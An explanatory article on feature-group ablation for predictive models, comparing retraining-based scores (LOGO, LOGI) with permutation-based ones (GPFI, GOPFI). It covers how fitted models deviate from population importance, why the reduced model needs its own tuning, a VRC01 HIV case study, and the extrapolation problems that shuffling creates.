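# Feature-Group Ablation: Measuring What Groups of Inputs Contribute to a Model's Predictions

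## What is feature-group ablation?

Feature-group ablation is a method for measuring how much a set of inputs contributes to a predictive model's accuracy. An analyst removes the whole set and takes the resulting drop in accuracy as the set's contribution.

A hospital might use a model to estimate each patient's risk of readmission within thirty days. The model uses demographic data (such as age and postcode), laboratory results, and the text of clinical notes. Blood tests cost money, and notes contain private information and need software to turn them into numbers, so the hospital wants to know what each kind of information contributes to the predictions. Scores for single inputs don't help much, because the notes alone may enter the model as several hundred numbers, and removing any one of them barely changes the predictions.

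In machine learning, a *feature* is an input variable, and a *model* is a function f that turns the features of one case (here, a patient) into a prediction of an outcome Y. A *loss* function ℓ measures the error of a prediction, often as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Analysts estimate a model's expected loss by averaging the loss over *held-out data*, cases not used in training, because models usually fit their training cases better than new ones. A *feature group* is a set of features that the analyst removes or credits as one unit.

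Some groups are obvious, such as the readings from one sensor or the columns that encode one categorical variable. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, add a statistical reason for grouping. Many importance methods assume that features are independent, and an analyst can sometimes make this assumption hold between groups by putting correlated features in the same group.

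### The value of a set of features

Let D stand for all the features and S for any subset of them. The value function v(S) is the amount by which knowing the features in S lowers the expected loss, compared with predicting the same constant for everybody. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define it as

v(S) = min_c E[ℓ(c, Y)] − min_g E[ℓ(g(X_S), Y)]

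Here X_S denotes the features in S and E an average over the population. The first minimum runs over all constants c, the second over all functions g of the features in S. For the hospital, some invented figures show how it works:

- No features, constant prediction: expected loss 0.60, so v = 0.
- Demographics and laboratory results: expected loss 0.45, so v = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15.
- All three groups: expected loss 0.40, so v = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

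Adding the notes to the other two groups reduces the loss by 0.05. Suppose the best predictor that uses only the notes reaches a loss of 0.48. On their own, the notes then reduce the loss by 0.12, more than twice as much, presumably because they repeat some of the information in the laboratory results. Both figures are correct measures of what the notes contribute. Leave-one-group-out (LOGO) scores estimate the 0.05, and leave-one-group-in (LOGI) scores estimate the 0.12.

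Nobody can compute v exactly, because it depends on the best possible predictor and the whole population. Covert and colleagues also define a version for a single trained model f, v_f(S), which leaves the model unchanged. When only the features in S are known, the prediction is the average of f over the values the other features could take, given the known ones. v_f(S) is the fall in expected loss when these predictions replace f's overall average prediction. If f is the best possible predictor, v_f equals v for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities.

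### Two procedures and two targets

An analyst can remove a group in two ways. *Retraining* means deleting the group's columns from the data, fitting a new model on the rest, and comparing its held-out loss with that of the full model. *Re-scoring* means keeping the trained model, replacing the group's values in the held-out data, and measuring the loss again. The simplest replacement is to shuffle the values among patients, so that each patient has someone else's laboratory results.

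A retrained model can adapt to the missing group. Without laboratory results, for example, it may learn to rely more on diagnoses in the notes. In re-scoring, the model applies the rules it has already learned to other people's values. Re-scoring also takes much less computation, because retraining requires at least one new training run for every group.

The two procedures can rank the same features differently. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features. The model explained 90 per cent of the variance in the test data. Shuffling and retraining both placed temperature, season, humidity and days since the start of the record among the six most important features, but in different orders.

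Such disagreements are easier to understand if we distinguish two quantities. *Model reliance* is how much the output or accuracy of one fitted model depends on a group. *Population importance* is how much predictive information the group carries in the population that produced the data, regardless of the model used. For a group G, population importance equals v(D) − v(D∖G), where D∖G means all features except those in G. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call these extrinsic and intrinsic importance, respectively.

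Ewald and colleagues give an example of a model that relies heavily on a feature that carries no information about the target. Let Y be pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1, let X₁ be an unrelated feature with the same mean and variance, and let X₂ be an exact copy of X₁. The model predicts X₁ − X₂. On real data this is always 0, and the expected squared error is 1, the lowest any predictor can achieve. After X₁ is shuffled, the copies no longer match, so the prediction has variance 2 and the expected loss rises to 3. By this measure, the model relies heavily on X₁. In the more ordinary opposite case, a badly trained model ignores a useful feature, and its reliance on that feature is zero.

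Reliance also differs among models of similar quality. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), the source of the term model reliance, illustrates this with 300 simulated data points and a collection of classifiers that all fit them well. Some of these classifiers depend on the first feature more than others do, so that feature's score depends on which classifier is chosen. Population importance doesn't vary this way, because it is defined by only the best predictors with and without the group.

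Which quantity to measure depends on the decision. An auditor who asks whether a deployed hospital model uses postcodes needs to measure model reliance. Retraining without postcodes would produce a different model, whose accuracy is poor evidence of how the deployed one uses them. For a hospital deciding whether to keep paying for a blood panel, population importance is the better guide, since dropping the panel would mean training a new model anyway. Population importance also fits an example from Ewald and colleagues, in which a doctor with several biomarkers wants to know whether a particular one is necessary for the best prediction, and whether some set of the others could replace it.

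It is tempting to pair retraining with population importance and re-scoring with model reliance, and as a rule of thumb the pairing works. But a retrained score still comes from two fitted models, neither of which is the best possible predictor. Zhao and Williamson class leave-one-covariate-out scores, the single-feature form of retraining, as extrinsic for this reason. For squared error they give the size of the discrepancy exactly:

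expected score − population importance = (error of the reduced model) − (error of the full model)

"Error" here means the average squared difference between a fitted model's predictions and those of the best predictor with the same features. If the reduced model has an error of 0.03 and the full model has an error of 0.01, the score overstates the population importance by 0.02. If both models have the same error, the errors cancel and the score equals the population importance, even though neither model matches the best predictor for its features.

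In simulations, Zhao and Williamson found that estimates of the two quantities agreed best when the learning algorithm suited the process that generated the data. They also compared the two on genetic features of HIV-1 related to how well the antibody VRC01 neutralises the virus. The same three biologically relevant feature groups ranked among the highest in both analyses. An investigator may well want both numbers, one to measure how useful the features could be to a good predictor and one to measure how the present model uses them.

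### Origins of the term and the methods

The word ablation comes from the Latin *ablatus*, "carried away", and computer science took it from biology. In the nineteenth century the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed what the animals could no longer do. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the word in a 1974 tutorial on speech understanding systems, published in 1975. Engineers know how they built each component of such a system but not how much it contributes to overall performance, which they can measure by running the system without it. This works only if the system still runs with a component missing. Most predictive models need a value for every input, so anyone using feature ablation, whatever the form, has to choose what to put in place of the removed inputs.

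Researchers now use the word "ablation" for several practices. In deep learning, an ablation study often removes a new module to show that the module improves performance. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) notes that researchers frequently use such studies to justify a design after the fact, with little interest in the model's internal structure. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, ablation means overwriting internal activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the usual replacements: zeros, averages, added noise, or activations from a different input.

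Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, disabled units one at a time in a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6 per cent accuracy. Disabling one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another lowered it by only 1.4. Disabling units in pairs had a stronger effect than the sum of their individual effects. Feature-group ablation removes inputs rather than units inside the model, but the same thing can happen. When two inputs can substitute for each other, removing them one at a time understates their joint contribution.

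The statistical methods developed separately. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced permutation importance, the original form of re-scoring. This method shuffles one feature among the cases left out of a given tree's training data and records the rise in error. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2014; journal version 2015) extended the measure to groups by applying the same shuffle to every column in the group. Each patient would then receive another patient's complete set of laboratory results. This preserves the relations within the group but breaks its links with the outcome and with all other features.

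Gregorutti and colleagues also proved that a group's score can differ from the sum of its features' individual scores. The two are equal if the features contribute additively to the outcome and are independent of one another, but correlation within the group makes them differ. Suppose two features in a linear model each have variance 1 and coefficient 1. Each feature's individual score is 2. The pair's score is 4 if the features are independent, but 6 if their correlation is 0.5.

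Lei and colleagues proposed the retraining method for single features, called leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016; journal version 2018). The analyst refits the model without one feature and measures the increase in prediction error on new cases. Unlike a regression coefficient, this increase measures importance directly in terms of prediction and can be computed for any kind of model. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that leaving out several variables at once adds no conceptual difficulty. Au and colleagues later described group versions of both permutation and retraining. They also added scores that compare a group's performance with that of a model with no features, and used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, to divide performance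 among groups.

### Three choices behind every removal method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, brought 26 explanation methods into one scheme. All of them simulate the absence of features and record what changes. The authors trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two situations that are alike in every other respect. In their scheme, three choices define a method:

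1. *How it removes features.* It can set them to zero or to a default value, average the model's predictions over substitute values, or train a separate model without them.
2. *What model behaviour it measures.* This may be a single prediction, the loss on that prediction, or the average loss over a dataset.
3. *How it summarises the results.* A model with many features has a vast number of subsets, and the method has to condense its behaviour on them into one score per feature or a short list of features.

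The options for each choice can be combined freely, and Covert and colleagues combined them to create more than 60 new methods for their experiments. The table classifies the methods that matter most for feature groups by these choices, treating each group as a single feature.

| Method | How it removes features | What it measures | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation by retraining (LOGO, LOCO) | Separate model without them | Loss over a dataset | All features against all but the group |
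| Permutation importance | Shuffled values | Loss over a dataset | All features against all but the group |
| Conditional permutation | Values plausible given the other features | Loss over a dataset | All features against all but the group |
| Model on one group alone (LOGI) | Separate model with only the group | Loss over a dataset | The group against no features |
| SHAP | Average over substitute values | One prediction | Shapley value |
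| SAGE | Average over substitute values | Loss over a dataset | Shapley value |

SHAP, the most widely known method in the table, divides one prediction of a trained model among its features. Each feature's share, called its Shapley value, is its average contribution over all orders in which the features could become available. Group ablation by retraining differs from SHAP in all three columns. The difference in the middle column is easy to overlook. Ablation measures loss, which depends on actual outcomes, while SHAP doesn't use outcomes in its calculation. For example, SHAP might attribute eight percentage points of a patient's predicted risk to the laboratory results, and that figure would be the same whether or not the patient later returned to the hospital.

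When ablation and SHAP give conflicting results, an analyst can also run SAGE or permutation importance to help find which difference between the two methods causes the conflict. SAGE removes features and summarizes their effects with Shapley values, as SHAP does, but it measures loss. Permutation importance differs from retraining-based ablation only in how it removes features. The analyst can then check whether the new result still conflicts with ablation, SHAP or both.

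Retraining fits the scheme a little awkwardly. Covert and colleagues point out that the predictions without the group come from a different model, so the original f is used only for comparison. The score describes what the training procedure can achieve without the group, so an auditor should not treat it as a description of f.

The third choice also largely determines how much computation the analysis takes. Removing each of ten groups once takes ten comparisons with the full model. Computing an exact Shapley value requires evaluating the model on every subset of the ten groups, 1,024 in all, and if the analyst removes features by retraining, nearly every subset requires its own training run.

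## What does the score mean when the model is retrained?

The usual procedure for ablation by retraining has six steps:

1. Divide the cases at random into folds, often five or ten, and keep the same division for every model.
2. Hold out one fold. On the remaining cases, choose the full model's *hyperparameters* (settings fixed before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree) and train the model.
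3. Delete the group's columns, along with any columns computed from them. If the laboratory results go, a severity score that includes them has to go too.
4. Choose hyperparameters again for the features that remain, and train the reduced model on the same cases as the full one.
5. Measure both losses on the held-out fold, and subtract the full model's loss from the reduced model's.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other folds held out, and average the differences.

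In the hospital example, suppose removing the notes raises the loss by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.06 in three folds. The score is the average, 0.05. Using the same folds for both models cancels some of the noise, because a fold with many unpredictable patients raises both losses.

Measuring the loss on held-out cases is essential with flexible algorithms. In simulations for *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) scored some random forests on the cases used to train them. The resulting 95 per cent confidence intervals for one useful feature contained its true importance at most half the time, and in some settings never.

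Each fold produces new models, so the average score describes the learning algorithm at a given training set size rather than any single model. A hospital's notes might get a different score when the models are trained on 500 patients than when they are trained on 50,000.

### Leaving a group out and leaving only that group in

Au and colleagues define two scores based on retraining. Let f be the model trained on all features, g the model trained on X_rest (the features outside the group G), and h the model trained on the group alone. Let c be the prediction of a null model, which always predicts the average outcome or, in classification, the most common class. Then

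LOGO(G) = E[ℓ(g(X_rest), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

LOGI(G) = E[ℓ(c, Y)] − E[ℓ(h(X_G), Y)]

LOGO is useful for deciding whether to drop a group from a model that has all the others. Au and colleagues recommend LOGI when each additional group is expensive, for example when a clinic can afford only one kind of measurement. LOGI also suits research into which group of behaviours best predicts an outcome by itself.

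Au and colleagues propose a sequential procedure that extends LOGI to combinations of groups. The analyst starts with the group that has the highest LOGI score, then keeps adding whichever group improves the predictions most, and stops when the improvement falls below a chosen threshold. Repeating this on many random subsamples shows which combinations come up consistently.

Even when the two scores have the same target, their estimates can differ. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, Au and colleagues included a group of ten features that was independent of all the other groups. It contributed a variance of 1 to the outcome, so both scores should have been close to 1. The LOGO score was 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across ten folds, while the LOGI score was 0.58, with a standard deviation of 1.01. The other groups accounted for about four-fifths of the outcome's variance, which was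 noise for a model that lacked them. This probably explains the LOGI score's lower average and wider spread.

### The population target

With unlimited data and an ideal learning algorithm, the LOGO score would equal the population importance. Williamson and colleagues define population importance for a general measure of predictiveness V, where higher is better:

population importance of G = V(best predictor with all features) − V(best predictor without G)

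It can't be negative, because the predictors that use all features include those that ignore the group. The definition covers four common measures:

| Measure | Definition | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| R² | Share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain | Average outcome given the features |
| Deviance | Proportional fall in cross-entropy compared with predicting the overall rate for everybody | Probability of the outcome given the features |
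| Accuracy | Share of cases classified correctly | "Yes" if that probability is above one half, otherwise "no" |
| AUC | Chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher prediction than a random case without it | Probability of the outcome given the features |

The first two are rescaled versions of the value function v. Dividing the rise in squared error by the outcome's variance gives the drop in R². Dividing the rise in cross-entropy by the cross-entropy of the constant prediction gives the drop in deviance.

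Accuracy can miss information that the other measures detect. Suppose a set of patients all appear to have a 20 per cent risk of readmission, and the notes divide them into halves with risks of 10 and 30 per cent. Adding the notes improves the deviance, but accuracy stays the same because the best guess for every patient is still "no readmission".

The relative sizes of scores also depend on the measure. In one of the simulations by Williamson and colleagues, two features affected a yes-or-no outcome with coefficients of 2.5 and 3.5. Their population importance was 0.136 and 0.236 when measured by accuracy, and 0.105 and 0.221 when measured by AUC. The second feature was 1.7 times as important as the first by accuracy, but 2.1 times as important by AUC.

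### What the rise in squared error measures

For squared error, population importance has a second interpretation, as the distance between two predictors. Let m be the best predictor with all features, which is the average of Y given X, and let r be the best predictor without the group, which is the average of Y given X_rest. The error of r splits into two parts:

Y − r = (Y − m) + (m − r)

Squaring both sides and averaging gives

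E[(Y − r)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − r)²] + 2E[(Y − m)(m − r)]

The last term is zero. Among cases with identical features, m − r is a constant, and Y − m averages to zero because m is the average of Y for those cases. What remains is

E[(Y − r)²] − E[(Y − m)²] = E[(m − r)²]

The left side is the rise in loss when the group is missing. The right side is the mean squared difference between the two best predictors. Since R² equals 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of Y, the same quantity is also

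Var(Y) × (R² with all features − R² without the group)

*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) gives both forms for single features and defines the importance of a set of features as the mean squared difference.

An analyst can use the identity to express a score in the outcome's own units. Suppose the hospital predicts length of stay, which has a variance of 10 squared days, and removing the laboratory results lowers the best achievable R² from 0.40 to 0.34. The loss rises by 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 squared days. Taking the square root, the best predictions with and without the laboratory results typically differ by about 0.77 days.

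### What a score of zero implies

The outcome and a group are *conditionally independent* given the other features if learning the group's values would not change the outcome probabilities for someone who already knows the other features. In that case, the group can't improve the best predictor, so its population importance is zero. If the population importance is above zero, the outcome and the group must therefore be conditionally dependent. Ewald and colleagues state this result for squared error and cross-entropy.

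The converse, that zero importance proves conditional independence, holds for cross-entropy but not for squared error. With cross-entropy, the rise in loss equals the conditional mutual information between the group and the outcome, which is zero only when the two are conditionally independent. With squared error, importance depends only on how the group changes the average outcome. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which Y scatters around X₂, and X₁ affects only how widely it scatters. The best prediction is X₂ whether or not X₁ is available, so X₁ has zero importance even though Y depends on it. A hospital could get a similar result if an illness made the length of patients' stays more variable without changing the average.

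This problem doesn't arise for squared error when the outcome is yes or no, because the average then determines the whole distribution. Accuracy still has the problem, as the example with risks of 10 and 30 per cent shows.

Conditional independence is also a weaker finding than it may sound. A group that duplicates information in other features has zero importance, however strongly it is related to the outcome. Near-duplicates have a similar effect. For a single feature with coefficient β in a linear model, Verdinelli and Wasserman show that

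population importance = β² × (variance of the feature that the other features can't predict)

A feature with a coefficient of 3 and a variance of 1 has an importance of 9 if it is independent of the other features. If the others predict all but 0.01 of its variance, its importance is 0.09. Verdinelli and Wasserman warn that a reader could take such a low score to mean that the best predictor hardly depends on the feature. They suggest dividing the score by the unpredictable variance, which would give 9 in both cases. If the feature exactly duplicates another, that variance is zero and the division is impossible.

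A LOGI target of zero means something different, because it concerns how the group relates to the outcome when nothing else is known. In another example from Ewald and colleagues, the features are two fair coin tosses, and the outcome is "yes" if exactly one coin shows heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, so each has a LOGI target of zero. Together they predict it perfectly, and removing either one makes the predictions no better than chance.

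### How fitted models miss the target

All these results assume the best possible predictors, and Ewald and colleagues consider it virtually impossible in practice to be certain of having one. For ordinary fitted models, the discrepancy that Zhao and Williamson describe follows from the same algebra as before. When f and g are measured on new cases,

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(f − m)²]

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − r)²] + E[(g − r)²]

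The last term in each line is the model's *excess error*, the part of its loss that a better model with the same features could avoid. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

expected score = population importance + (excess error of g) − (excess error of f)

The same equation holds for other losses if we define excess error as the fitted model's loss minus the lowest achievable loss, although that difference is no longer a squared distance.

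**Groups of noise features can have negative scores.** A noise group has zero population importance, but removing it usually makes the model easier to fit. In ordinary linear regression with p independent, normally distributed features, n training cases, no intercept and noise of variance σ² in the target, the expected excess error is σ²p/(n − p − 1). Suppose that σ² = 1, n = 200, and 20 of the 40 features are pure noise. The full model's expected excess error is 40/159, or about 0.25. Removing the noise group lowers it to 20/179, or about 0.11, so the group's expected score is about −0.14.

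A useful group can have a negative score for the same reason. If those 20 features had a combined population importance of 0.05, the expected score would still be about −0.08. With only 200 cases, estimating 20 extra coefficients reduces accuracy by more than the information improves it. With 20,000 cases, the reduction would be about 0.001, and the score would be close to 0.05. A negative score shows that the group doesn't help this algorithm with this amount of data, but the group may still be informative.

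Zhao and Williamson observed small negative scores in a simulation with 2,000 cases and 800 features in 14 groups, 11 of which were pure noise. They used an ensemble of models trained on random selections of cases and groups, which avoids separate retraining for each group. Over 500 repetitions, the noise groups had average scores between −0.0050 and −0.0024. When they instead retrained a model without each group in turn, the averages were slightly positive, between 0.0016 and 0.0029. The three informative groups scored at least 0.05 with either method, so these deviations from zero didn't affect which groups ranked highest.

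**An unsuitable algorithm can make scores too low.** In another simulation by Zhao and Williamson, with 1,000 cases and 60 features, two features determined the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and each had a population importance of 0.0710. Retraining with logistic regression, which suited the way they generated the data, gave an average score of 0.0720. Linear regression gave 0.0619, a random forest gave 0.0592, and an ensemble of deliberately crude forests gave 0.0363, about half the correct value. A model that can't make full use of a feature has more excess error when the feature is present, and the identity subtracts that error from the score.

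### Why the reduced model needs its own tuning

A poorly tuned reduced model inflates the score. This can easily happen when an analyst tunes the full model carefully and then reuses its hyperparameters after deleting the group. Those hyperparameters give the full model a low excess error, but they may be a poor fit for the smaller set of features.

Suppose the population importance of the laboratory results is 0.02 and the full model's excess error is 0.01. With the old settings, the reduced model has an excess error of 0.04, and the expected score is 0.02 + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.05. If retuning lowers the reduced model's excess error to 0.015, the expected score falls to 0.025, so half of the original score came from keeping the old settings.

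Reused settings can even give a positive score to a group that adds no information. Ridge regression is a form of linear regression that shrinks coefficients by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of their squares, to the average squared error. If a model contains a feature and an exact copy of it, the model divides the coefficient b equally between them, and the penalty is λ × 2 × (b/2)² = λb²/2. If the analyst deletes the copy and retrains the model with the same λ, putting the whole coefficient on the remaining feature doubles the penalty to λb², so the model shrinks its predictions more.

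An example with exaggerated figures shows the effect. Let the feature have a variance of 1 and a true coefficient of 3, and let λ be 0.5. In a very large sample, the full model's combined coefficient is 3/1.25 = 2.4, and its excess error is (3 − 2.4)² = 0.36. The reduced model's coefficient is 3/1.5 = 2, and its excess error is 1. The copy therefore scores 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, even though its population importance is zero. Halving λ after the deletion would restore the original predictions and bring the score to zero. Retraining can find the halved λ only if it includes a new hyperparameter search.

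The effect of some settings also depends on the number of features. At each split, a random forest considers a random subset of features, whose size is a hyperparameter. A subset of 28 is small if there are 800 features, but it includes every feature if only 28 remain. In their analysis of HIV data, Williamson and colleagues set the size to a multiple of the square root of the number of features instead of a fixed number. They also used cross-validation to choose how much weight to give each of several algorithms.

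Published definitions differ on whether to retune hyperparameters when retraining. Ewald and colleagues define the retraining score with the learning algorithm and its hyperparameters held fixed. That definition suits an engineer who wants to know what will happen if someone deletes the columns and reruns an existing program unchanged. Retuning is safer for estimating population importance, provided that both models get the same amount of tuning. If the analyst tunes the reduced model more thoroughly than the full one, the score will tend to be too low.

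### An example from HIV research

The antibody VRC01 can neutralise many strains of HIV-1 by binding to the envelope protein on the virus's surface. In *Prediction of VRC01 neutralization sensitivity by HIV-1 gp160 sequence features*, Magaret, Benkeser and colleagues (2019) studied which parts of this protein predict whether VRC01 will work against a given virus. Their data covered 611 pseudoviruses, which are laboratory viruses made from infected people's blood samples. They described the protein's amino acids with about 800 features and also defined 13 groups of features by biological role.

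Researchers planned to use the rankings to help test whether the protection that VRC01 gave in two clinical trials depended on features of the virus. According to *Application of the SLAPNAP statistical learning tool*, concentrating on the top-ranked features increases statistical power because it reduces the correction needed for multiple tests.

Williamson and colleagues used the same data to predict whether a low concentration of VRC01 was enough to neutralise half of the virus in a laboratory test. They combined lasso regression (which sets many coefficients to zero), random forests and boosted trees into one weighted predictor. For each feature group, they compared a model that used both the group and the virus's geographic region to one that used only the region. This comparison is close to a LOGI score, except that the null model includes region.

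Five groups stood out when measured by AUC. The sites where the virus attaches to the CD4 receptor on human cells had a p-value of 7.0 × 10⁻⁹, and the sites where VRC01 binds had a p-value of 8.1 × 10⁻⁹. The other three groups were sites with enough exposed surface area, sites that vary together with the VRC01 binding sites, and sites related to the attachment of sugar molecules. All five p-values were below 10⁻⁵, far smaller than the threshold of 0.0038 that Williamson and colleagues used to account for 13 tests.

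In a supplementary analysis, they removed each group from the full set of features, as LOGO does. For AUC, only the VRC01 binding sites passed the threshold (p = 6.1 × 10⁻⁴), and no group passed it for accuracy. This is probably because the groups share much of their information, so most add little once the others are present. The comparison isn't perfect, because the supplementary analysis predicted a different outcome, whether a virus was so resistant that the test could not determine the required concentration. But that outcome was not harder to predict. The combined predictor had an AUC of 0.90 for it (95 per cent interval 0.87 to 0.94), compared with 0.83 (0.80 to 0.86) for the outcome in the main analysis.

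Zhao and Williamson returned to the main outcome and the 611 viruses with 14 overlapping groups, including one for geography. They used lasso regression, removed each group from the full set, and measured importance by squared error. They compared ordinary retraining with their ensemble method and calculated 90 per cent intervals for both. Three groups ranked among the highest with both methods: the VRC01 binding sites, the CD4 binding sites and the exposed sites. Viral geometry, geography and the number of cysteines (one type of amino acid) were among those that contributed little.

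The ensemble also gave a fairly high score to a group of sugar-attachment sites specific to VRC01, but that group did not stand out in the same way after retraining. Zhao and Williamson interpret this cautiously because the sample was small for so many correlated features. The ensemble's intervals were generally narrower, and more of them excluded zero, but its scores are not necessarily better estimates of population importance. Differences in excess error can shift a score even when its interval is narrow.

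Scores for single features were less informative. Within the group of VRC01 binding sites, individual features often had wide intervals that included zero after retraining, even though the group ranked near the top. The predictive information was probably spread over many correlated positions in the protein, so removing one position at a time had little effect.

### What retraining can't show about the original model

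A LOGO score depends on the original model only through its held-out loss, so two models that use a group very differently can get the same score. Suppose two hospital models both have a held-out loss of 0.40. Model A relies heavily on postcodes, while model B ignores them and relies on neighbourhood income, which happens to carry the same information. A new model trained without postcodes also reaches a loss of 0.40 by using income. The LOGO score for postcodes is therefore zero for both models, although changing a patient's postcode could greatly alter model A's prediction and would have no effect on model B's. To tell the models apart, an auditor has to keep each one as it is and change the postcodes in its inputs.

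## What happens if the trained model is kept and only its inputs change?

An auditor can tell models A and B apart by shuffling the postcodes among the held-out patients and measuring each model's loss again. Model A's loss rises because the model now bases its predictions on other people's postcodes. Model B ignores postcodes, so its loss stays at 0.40. The auditor doesn't need to see inside either model. But the score depends on which values replace the originals, and some replacements produce combinations that no real patient could have.

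### Constants, shuffled values and conditional draws

The simplest replacement is a constant, usually the mean of each column. Every patient then has the same laboratory results, so the model can't use them to distinguish between patients. However, an average input doesn't always produce an average prediction. Suppose X has a standard normal distribution, the outcome is exactly X², and the model predicts it perfectly. If the analyst replaces every X with its mean of 0, the model predicts 0 for every case, and the expected squared error rises from 0 to 3. Predicting the average outcome, 1, for every case would give an error of only 2. The extra 1 comes from a badly chosen constant rather than from lost information. The same problem could arise with potassium, because both low and high levels are dangerous and a mean level makes every patient look healthy.

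Shuffling still gives the model the usual mix of low, normal and high values, but it breaks their connection with the patient's other features.

A *conditional draw* keeps the connection with the other features. It is a value that this patient could plausibly have had, given everything outside the group. Analysts rarely know the distribution of plausible values and have to estimate it. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, analyse a common method with four steps:

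1. Train a model to predict the group's values from the other features.
2. Subtract the predicted values from the actual ones to get residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases.
4. Add each case's new residual to its predicted value.

For example, a patient's other features might predict a haemoglobin level of 12 when the actual level is 13, which leaves a residual of 1. If the shuffle gives this patient a residual of −0.5, the new level is 11.5. The draws are correct if the residuals are independent of the other features. They are not independent if haemoglobin varies far more in intensive care than on other wards, and some healthy patients will then receive implausibly large residuals. For categorical features, *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) suggests estimating the probability of each category with logistic regression.

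### Grouped permutation importance

Au and colleagues define two scores based on shuffling. Let X̃ be the features of another, randomly chosen case. Then

GPFI(G) = E[ℓ(f(X̃_G, X_rest), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

GOPFI(G) = E[ℓ(f(X̃), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(X_G, X̃_rest), Y)]

Grouped permutation feature importance (GPFI) is the rise in loss when the analyst shuffles the group's values and leaves all other features unchanged. Group-only permutation feature importance (GOPFI) is the drop in loss when the analyst starts with all features shuffled and restores the group's original values. The two scores correspond roughly to LOGO and LOGI, but GPFI and GOPFI use the same trained model f throughout.

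Each shuffle is random, so analysts usually average the results of several. In an example from *xplainfi* (2026), a package for the programming language R, a model's squared error was 0.07 on the original data and 6.50, 6.46 and 6.68 after three shuffles of the same feature. The package can also train a new model on each of several random subsets of the data and average the scores. That average describes the learning algorithm instead of one model.

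The analyst has to shuffle a group's columns together, as Gregorutti and colleagues did, because separate shuffles would also break the relations within the group. For example, if four columns encode a patient's blood type, separate shuffles would give some patients two blood types and others none.

Shuffling columns separately can also make a group's score too high or too low. In the earlier example, the model predicts X₁ − X₂, and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. Shuffling both columns together leaves every prediction at 0, so the group correctly scores 0. Shuffling them separately gives the predictions a variance of 2 and the group a score of 2, which is too high. For the pair of features with coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the joint score is 6, but separate shuffles would give only 5 because the replacement values no longer vary together.

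Even a correct joint shuffle can give a very different result from retraining. Au and colleagues' simulation, which gave an independent group a LOGO score of 1.01, also included two other groups of ten features that were almost exact copies of each other. The signal shared by the copies had a coefficient of 2, compared with 1 for the independent group's signal. The model was a support vector machine, which can fit curved relationships.

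| Group | GPFI | GOPFI | LOGO | LOGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 2.64 | 6.04 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| Second copy | 2.57 | 5.90 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| Independent group | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

The trained model evidently used both copies, so shuffling either one increased its error. A linear model that divided the signal equally between them would have a GPFI of 2 and a GOPFI of 6 for each copy, close to the observed values. Retraining without one copy did not increase the error, because the new model could use the other. The two copies would therefore rank first among the groups by GPFI but last by LOGO.

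### Predictions for impossible cases

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, object to shuffling because it can force a model to *extrapolate*, or make predictions for cases unlike any in its training data. In their example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy status as inputs. Shuffling pregnancy status forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the predictions for them depend on how the learning algorithm happens to extrapolate.

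The problem also arises with measurements. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a model for telescope images that has density as one of its features, calculated from an image's size, width and length. Shuffling density alone gives images density values that are inconsistent with those three measurements.

To measure the effect on importance scores, Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and this outcome:

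y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 simulated cases, shuffled each feature in turn, and averaged the resulting ranks over 50 simulations. They used one version of the data in which all the features were independent and another in which x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1.

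Ranking the features by their coefficients would put x₁₀ first, x₉ second, and x₁ to x₅ tied behind them. All three kinds of model produced this order when the features were independent. With the correlation of 0.9, only the linear regressions still produced it. The forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉ as well.

More data only partly corrected the bias. Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, which should have given these features an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. As the sample grew towards 5,000 cases, the bias disappeared when correlation was weak. When correlation was strong, the bias shrank, but the average rank never fell below 5.

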